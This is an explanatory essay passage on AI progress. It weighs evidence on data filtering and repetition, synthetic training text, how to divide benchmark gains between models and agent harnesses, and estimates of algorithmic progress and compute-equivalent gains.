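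In their formula, error falls with the number of examples *n* as *n*^*b*, where *b* is negative and a larger size of *b* means more useful data. When the model sees an example for the (*k* + 1)th time, its exponent is

*b*ₖ₊₁ = *b* × (1/2)^(*k*/*τ*).

If *τ* is 10, the exponent has halved by the 11th viewing. After enough repeats, a good example is therefore worth less than a mediocre one that the model has never seen. A fixed multiplier can't represent this, because *q* falls during training.

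Language models can be trained on the same text more than once with little loss. Fang and colleagues report that earlier work found training on the same text up to four times to be nearly as good as training on new text. They built on this by increasing weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero and makes it harder for the model to memorise text. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 55.0 after training once on 252 billion different tokens. When trained ten times on a tenth of that text, it scored 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with twice as much. With higher weight decay, ten passes through DCLM-Baseline also worked better than one pass through RefinedWeb, the dataset it came from, which is ten times larger. Fang and colleagues add that the advantage would probably disappear if text were much scarcer than computation.

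The best filter also changes when nothing is repeated. In the Apple study, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best with budgets below 10²¹ operations and the top 10% at around 10²². The fitted curves favour the top 30% beyond 10²³, which is above the range of the runs behind them. The researchers summarise the trend as

best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25,

where *C* is the number of operations. They suggest that a small model has no capacity to spare for noisy text, while a large one can find something useful in it. The trend was much weaker when they kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer, as companies often do to make a model cheap to run.

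This appears to conflict with Li, Fang and colleagues, who found that datasets ranked similarly at every model size they tried. The correlation between scores was 0.98 for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but only 0.84 for 0.4 billion and 7 billion, so small experiments are a less reliable guide to much larger models. Their data pools also grew with model size and always held about 57 times as many tokens as a model was trained on, so good text never ran out.

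### Whether to filter at all

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of unlimited computation and limited text. They applied five filters of different strictness to 670 million tokens of raw web text, then trained models of several sizes on the raw and filtered text until the models stopped improving or the budget ran out. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the raw text than on the output of most filters, however long it trained. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the raw text than on the output of any of the five filters.

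Large models even benefited from damaged text. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words in additional web pages and added them to the pool. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with up to several times as much shuffled text as real text. A shuffled sentence about Paris and France still links the two words. However, they expect a model to learn false claims that it often reads in fluent text, such as that the capital of France is Copenhagen. They searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and found at least ten times as many pages that supported the right answer as contradicted it.

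Part of the result comes from the small size of the pool. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of it, or 14 million tokens, so a training run of 10 billion tokens would repeat them about 700 times, which few developers would do. The comparison with RefinedWeb is more realistic, because that filter keeps 13% and Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with pools of up to 10 billion tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text began to outperform filtered text after about one pass through the smallest pool and about ten passes through the largest.

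Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would beat RefinedWeb for the whole 240-trillion-token pool at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Under the Apple formula, taken literally, the share of the pool worth keeping reaches 100% much earlier, at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the Apple researchers studied how strictly to select from a pool that others had already cleaned, while Mohri and colleagues studied whether to clean the pool at all. Both estimates are extrapolations far beyond the experiments. Until computing budgets approach such levels, filtering should continue to save computation, but large developers should probably filter less strictly than small ones.

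Data and scale therefore interact, much as a model and its harness do. The best dataset for a small model may be wrong for a large one, so a team that picks its data in small experiments can carry the wrong filter into its largest run. Strict filters also have drawbacks that English benchmarks don't measure. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) warns developers not to discard useful text in less common languages just because it looks repetitive.

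### Text that resembles the tests

Developers judge filters by benchmark scores, so a filter may succeed by selecting text that looks like the benchmarks. In the simplest case, the training text contains the test questions. Li, Fang and colleagues removed passages that matched questions and answers from two benchmarks and trained the model again. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on the other, so copied questions don't explain their results. This check is less useful for synthetic text, because a search for matching words can't find a question that a model has rephrased.

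Text can also resemble a test without containing any of its questions. The Apple researchers examined this by choosing text to suit benchmarks on purpose. They made one selection that resembled their ten main benchmarks and another that resembled 39 others, then tested models with 7 billion parameters on both groups:

| Training data | Ten main benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to resemble the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
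| Chosen to resemble the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The first selection did best on the ten benchmarks and worst on the rest, so part of its advantage was specialisation. A team could cause the same problem unintentionally by repeatedly adjusting a filter until a few scores improve. But the second selection scored 65.0 on ten benchmarks not used to choose it, compared with 63.3 for the unselected pool, so some of the benefit of good data is general. The benefit on unseen tests also grew as the researchers targeted more benchmarks, which suggests that a developer should judge a filter on many tasks and hold some of them back until the end.

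### Text written by a stronger model

If GPT-3.5 wrote part of phi-1's training text, some of phi-1's ability may come from the computation used to train GPT-3.5. Synthetic text would then transfer the benefits of scale from one model to another instead of replacing scale.

This objection is weaker when a model only rephrases existing pages, because the facts come from those pages. Models trained on the Nemotron-CC pool, which includes rephrased text, averaged 64.9 on the ten benchmarks without further filtering, compared with 63.3 for the pool that Li, Fang and colleagues built. But the pools' makers also cleaned them and removed duplicates differently, so rephrasing may account for only part of the gain. Researchers would need to have weak and strong models rewrite the same pages to separate the effect of the rewriting model's ability from the benefit of clearer text.

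Filtering transfers even less from existing language models to a new one. The DCLM-Baseline classifier was trained on a question-and-answer collection that contains many answers from language models. Those answers influenced which web pages the classifier chose, but the new model never read them as part of DCLM-Baseline.

A fair comparison should also count the computation used to generate the training text. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 3.8 × 10²² operations to write 1.9 trillion tokens. That is nearly two-thirds of what it takes to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Developers can reuse the text for many models, so each model's share of this computation is small. But someone has to train a capable model to write the text first, so results from small models that learn from larger ones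 are weak evidence that better data can replace scale for the most capable models.

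## Scale, data or composition: what accounts for progress

Text written by a stronger model combines the benefits of data and scale. Similar overlaps complicate the wider dispute over what drives AI progress. The main positions emphasise different causes, but some are compatible.

### Four explanations of progress

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation work best in the long run. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what human experts knew. This helped for a while, but methods that relied on large amounts of search or learning eventually did much better. In his view, as computation gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it keep improving, while built-in knowledge soon stops helping and can get in the way.

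In the essay, Sutton named both search and learning as methods that scale, though people often cite it in support of ever larger models. Search can be a separate component, as it was in AlphaGo and AlphaCode 2, so his argument is compatible with composed systems. It does count against parts that encode someone's idea of how to do a task, such as the fixed order of steps in the online shop's system.

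Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes that most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking for better architectures. It adds that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei credit scaling laws, such as the Chinchilla formula, with leading them to the current approach. Both have a commercial interest in this view, since they founded companies that raise large sums to train models.

Zaharia and colleagues argued in 2024 that the best results increasingly come from compound systems. They noted that a system can be redesigned quickly and can look up current information, while a model's knowledge is fixed when training ends. They also cited a finding from Databricks that 60% of applications built on language models used retrieval and 30% used chains of several steps. Zaharia co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building such applications. The figures show that compound systems were popular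 with its customers, but they do not measure how much of AI's progress came from those systems.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that returns to scale alone are falling. She asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay about rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that the relationship between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary on the 2025 essay, reports that Hooker found a systematic trend of this kind in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

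These comparisons show that newer small models can beat older large ones, but parameter count is only one part of scale. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Llama took about a fifth as much computation as training Falcon, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Some of Llama's advantage therefore came from more data, which is also a form of scale.

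Hooker has commercial interests too. Aya 23 came from the research group she led at the AI company Cohere. Fortune (2026) describes her new company, Adaption Labs, as a significant bet against the industry's faith in scale. Adaption Labs has raised $50 million and aims to build models that learn continuously without expensive retraining.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (March 2026), Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton University propose replacing large general models with societies of small specialised ones. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise concepts and rules. In other fields, they say, developers should first write down the relevant concepts and their connections, for example in a knowledge graph. Developers could then generate exercises from the graph and train a small model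 on them. A coordinating model would divide each question among the specialists and combine their answers.

Belova and colleagues also argue that specialists would use less energy, because most of the energy now goes into running models instead of training them, and a small model can run on a phone. They cite systems built for hard scientific problems, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence that specialists can excel. But the teams behind those systems knew which problem they wanted to solve. A society of models would also have to choose the right specialists for each question, and a wrong choice could spoil the answer even if every specialist were excellent.

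### Dividing one gain between two causes

To compare these positions, it would help to know what share of an improvement came from each cause. But if the causes interact, there is no unique way to calculate the shares. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of research on agents and harnesses, report these scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| | Terminus 2 harness | Codex CLI harness |
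|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% |

Suppose a developer starts with GPT-5 in the Terminus 2 harness and replaces both the model and the harness, raising the score by 27.7 percentage points. Replacing the model first adds 18.8 points, and the new harness then adds 8.9. Replacing the harness first adds 14.4 points, and the new model then adds 13.3. The model's share of the gain is therefore 68% if it is replaced first and 48% if it is replaced second.

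The total gain can also be written as

total = *m* + *h* + *i*,

where *m* is the gain from changing only the model, *h* the gain from changing only the harness, and *i* whatever remains. Here *m* is 18.8, *h* is 14.4 and *i* is −5.5, so the two improvements overlap. One convention, the Shapley value, averages each part's contribution over every possible order. It assigns 16.05 points to the model and 11.65 to the harness. This is a fair way to split a bill, but it can't tell the developer what either part would add to another system.

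The interaction can also change from one set of tasks to another. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four harnesses with several models and measured how often each pair finished normally with a result that could be scored, whether or not it was correct. A pair's interaction effect on this measure was sometimes positive on one benchmark and negative on another, so a pair that works unusually well together on one kind of task may work badly together on another.

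### From 0.5% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

Calculating even these shares requires all four scores, and one of them is missing in one of the most striking recent cases. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions, so an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. According to the April revision of the foundation's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models at launch, 0.50%.

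The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day in September. Its Standard harness treats every vendor's models alike, while its Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | missing |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The foundation treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure. If the model changes first, the model accounts for 62.2 points of the rise and the harness for 37.2. Calculating the shares in the other order would require the older model's score in the newer harness. If that score were still 0.50%, the harness would add nothing and the new model would add all 99.4 points. If it were 40%, the harness would add 39.5 points and the model 59.9. An older OpenAI model would make a better test than Claude, which might not work well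 with features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

Whether the new model or the new harness contributed more also depends on the unit of measurement. A model that already scores 62.7% can gain at most 37.3 points from a new harness, whereas odds have no upper limit. If the scores are treated as success rates, 0.50% means odds of 1 to 199, 62.7% means about 1.7 to 1, and 99.9% means 999 to 1. The new model multiplied the odds by about 330 and the new harness by about 590. By this measure the harness contributed more, although the result depends heavily on the last digit of 99.9%.

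Astra's Standard score was still 62.7% without OpenAI's harness features, so those features can't explain most of the rise. But the scores don't identify what made the model better. OpenAI could have used more computation, better data or more practice at similar games.

### Changing only the model or only the harness

Other studies fix one part and vary the other. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests agents on professional work that experts had already done, such as planning the path of a cutting machine or analysing a company's financial filings. The public version has 152 tasks from 55 fields. In the harness OpenClaw, the share of tasks that earned full marks ranged from 4.3% with Grok 4.3 to 21.1% with GPT-5.5, a difference of 16.8 points across twelve models by the paper's count. The range was 4.9 points across five harnesses running GPT-5.5, and 7.2 points across three running Claude Opus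 4.7. *Agents' Last Exam* concludes that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice of harness.

That ratio is partly due to comparing more models than harnesses, because a larger group usually has a wider range of scores. The paper's main results list 14 models in OpenClaw. If model and harness scores were normally distributed and varied equally, the range across 14 models would on average be about 1.5 times the range across five harnesses and twice the range across three. After adjusting for this, the models varied about 2.3 times as much as the harnesses running GPT-5.5, but only about 1.2 times as much as those running Opus.

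The calculation also leaves out GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested in three harnesses. One was ALE-Claw, their own simplified version of OpenClaw:

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 20.5% | 21.1% | 0.6 points |
| ALE-Claw | 11.8% | 23.0% | 11.2 points |
| Codex | 7.2% | 24.0% | 16.8 points |

The harnesses differed by 13.3 points with GPT-5.4, nearly three times as much as with GPT-5.5. Switching to GPT-5.5 barely raised the score in OpenClaw, but in Codex it raised the score by as much as the gap between the best and worst models in OpenClaw. GPT-5.5 may work better across different harnesses. A fault in the set-up could also have caused GPT-5.4's low score in Codex, and Liu and Han point out that most of the benchmark's harness comparisons come from single runs. With 152 tasks, a difference of 4.9 points is only seven or eight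 tasks.

*Agents' Last Exam* also supports its conclusion with an analysis of why Claude Opus 4.7 failed in Claude Code. Excluding runs that timed out, 31% of the failures came from misunderstanding the subject and 47% from choosing a poor approach. The paper attributes both kinds of failure to the model. However, the second kind includes cases where the agent stopped too early, which make up 17% of all the failures. A harness that tells the model to continue, as openJiuwen does, might have prevented some of these.

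Harnesses had a larger effect on results in office work. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models, each in five harnesses with two sets of tools. For a typical model and set of tools, the best harness scored 8.6 points higher than the worst. The difference ranged from 3.5 to 15.4 points.

Guo and colleagues collected public results on SWE-bench Verified in which either the model or the harness changed. An extended version of the SWE-agent harness solved 49.0% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, a gain of 24.2 points. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the fixed model, scores ranged over 20 points, from 33.6% in an early version of SWE-agent to 53.6% in the PatchPilot harness. Guo and colleagues warn that these aren't controlled experiments, because the teams used different settings for reasoning and retries.

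On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the survey found 20 models with scores from at least three harnesses. The median range was 13.6 points, compared with 4.9 in *Agents' Last Exam*. Teams choose what to submit to this leaderboard. Some submit harnesses adjusted for it, while others submit a very simple harness as a baseline, which widens the range. The survey's results for web browsing vary even more. GPT-4o completed 13.1% of WebArena tasks without a harness and 54.6% with the best one. This shows how much a model gains from being able to act and see the results, but it is weak evidence of how much two good harnesses differ.

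### A newer model is not just a larger one

Newer models usually do better in the same harness in these studies, but this doesn't establish that scale accounts for all of the improvement. Claude Opus 4 may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in size, training text, computation and the amount of practice it had at repairing software, and Anthropic doesn't publish enough detail to separate the effects of these differences. Part of the improvement may even have originated in prompts and harnesses, since developers now train models to do things that these used to do.

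A newer model doesn't always use more computation either. Transformer, a publication about AI, cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor. The article adds that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can both do this, so a smaller pretraining run doesn't mean that computation no longer matters.

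Comparing two sizes of model from the same family and generation isolates the effect of scale better. Guo and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1, where the 405-billion-parameter version took 4.4 times as much chip time to train as the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model scored 2.6 points higher on both MMLU and a programming test, and 1.7 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Guo and colleagues present these as modest returns.

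The gains from scale look larger when measured by the errors that remain. On GSM8K, Meta reported 95.1% for the smaller model and 96.8% for the larger, so the larger one made about a third fewer mistakes. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the Chinchilla formula predicts that increasing the parameters from 70 to 405 billion lowers the loss by only 0.037. Scaling laws have always included diminishing returns, so these don't show that scaling has stopped working. But they do make it more likely that a developer with a limited budget will get better value from improving the data or the harness.

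A model with more training also gets better results from the same amount of computation spent on answering. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* grouped models by training computation and compared their scores under the same token limits. Models with more training scored higher at every limit, which suggests that the best performance requires a lot of computation for both training and answering. But these models often have better data and newer methods, so not all of the difference is due to computation.

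### Measuring other improvements in computation

Researchers have tried to put all these improvements on one scale by converting them into training computation. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and others did this for methods such as better prompts, tools, harnesses and choosing the best of several answers. Let *f*(*C*) be the score that ordinary models reach on a benchmark after training with computation *C*. If an improved system scores *S*, its *compute-equivalent gain* is the number *g* that satisfies

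*f*(*g* × *C*) = *S*.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures the gain from a method applied after training by how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. If a model with a calculator does as well as one trained with five times the computation, the calculator's gain is 5. Most of the methods surveyed had a gain of more than 5 on a relevant benchmark, and some had more than 20. Applying a method typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This matters for rules that depend on training computation, because a model below a legal threshold can become much more capable without crossing it.

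The estimates were rough and are now mainly of historical interest because newer models incorporate some of the methods. Multiplying the gains together would also be wrong if the methods overlap. The measure works badly for tasks where scale hardly helps. In the invented programming contest of Zaharia and colleagues, tripling the computation adds only 5 points. If each further tripling also added 5 points, matching the better system's gain of 50 points would take ten triplings, or about 59,000 times the computation. That figure is large mostly because scale helps so little in the example.

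Researchers who estimate *algorithmic progress* ask a similar question about models trained in different years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and others used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a given quality of text prediction had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the requirement fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. They also concluded that increases in computation had improved prediction more than better algorithms had.

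The quality of text prediction doesn't show directly what a model can do. In December 2025, Ho and others therefore published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts models and benchmarks on a common scale. They predict a model's score as

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* now stands for the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through others that did. With this scale, Ho and others estimated how much less computation newer models need to reach the same capability. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

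Such estimates count everything that computation doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, which can include better data and later training as well as new architectures. They also usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of computation at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and others, 2025) challenges that assumption. Earlier work had implied that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and others removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a factor of 10. From published work, they estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10.

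Much of the missing progress came from an improvement that grows with scale. Gundlach and others compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as computation increased. Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *C*^(−0.05) for an old design and *C*^(−0.06) for a new one, where *C* is again computation, and that the designs are equally good at *C*₀. To match the new design, the old one needs

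(*C*/*C*₀)^0.2

times as much computation. This is about 4 times when *C* is 1,000 times *C*₀, and about 40 times when *C* is 100 million times *C*₀.

When they included the scale-dependent gains, Gundlach and others could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers. This figure is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated from small experiments to much larger models. If they are right, algorithms improved much more slowly for small models than for large ones. The invention of the transformer and the growth in computation each made the other more valuable, so the progress cannot be divided between them.

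### Which claims survive

The evidence is hard to reconcile with the most extreme version of each position. Harnesses can't be responsible for most recent progress, because newer models have made large gains with unchanged harnesses. A large number of parameters isn't enough either, since a much smaller model outperformed Falcon. But scale still helps, as the larger Llama made fewer mistakes than the smaller one.

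Sutton's claim is harder to test because it concerns the long run, over no fixed period. A hand-built component that helps today doesn't refute it, because a later model could make the component unnecessary, which would support the claim. In Hu and colleagues' tests, planning lists added little, but task-specific subagents still helped. A team that needs a working system this year can accept Sutton's argument and still build components it expects to discard.

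The claim that composed systems produce the best results is true of agents almost by definition, because a model can't repair software or use a computer without a harness. A more informative claim is that developers can often get a given improvement faster or more cheaply by changing the system than by training a new model. The results in *Agents' Last Exam* are consistent with this, but they also show how much the benefit depends on the starting point. Moving from Codex to OpenClaw would have raised the score by 13 points for a user of GPT-5.4 but lowered it by 3 points for a user of GPT-5.5.

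Most of this evidence fits Hooker's narrower claim that training computation alone poorly predicts what a model can do. Whether her broader claim about the end of scaling is right depends on how much computation leading developers put into reinforcement learning and reasoning, which they rarely disclose.

The Princeton proposal remains largely untested as a foundation for general AI. In *Agents' Last Exam*, two leading general models did well in computational mathematics, as Belova and colleagues would expect, but they did about equally well in agriculture and environmental work, which have much less formal structure. The paper suggests that results differ between fields partly because models had more practice in some fields than others during training. If so, more practice might help a general model as much as a knowledge graph would help a specialist model.

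A direct test would be to train models of two sizes on each of two datasets and run each model in two harnesses. These eight combinations would be enough to show how scale, data and harness interact. But the results would apply only near the sizes tested, and no outside researcher can afford to repeat the test at the scale of the leading models.
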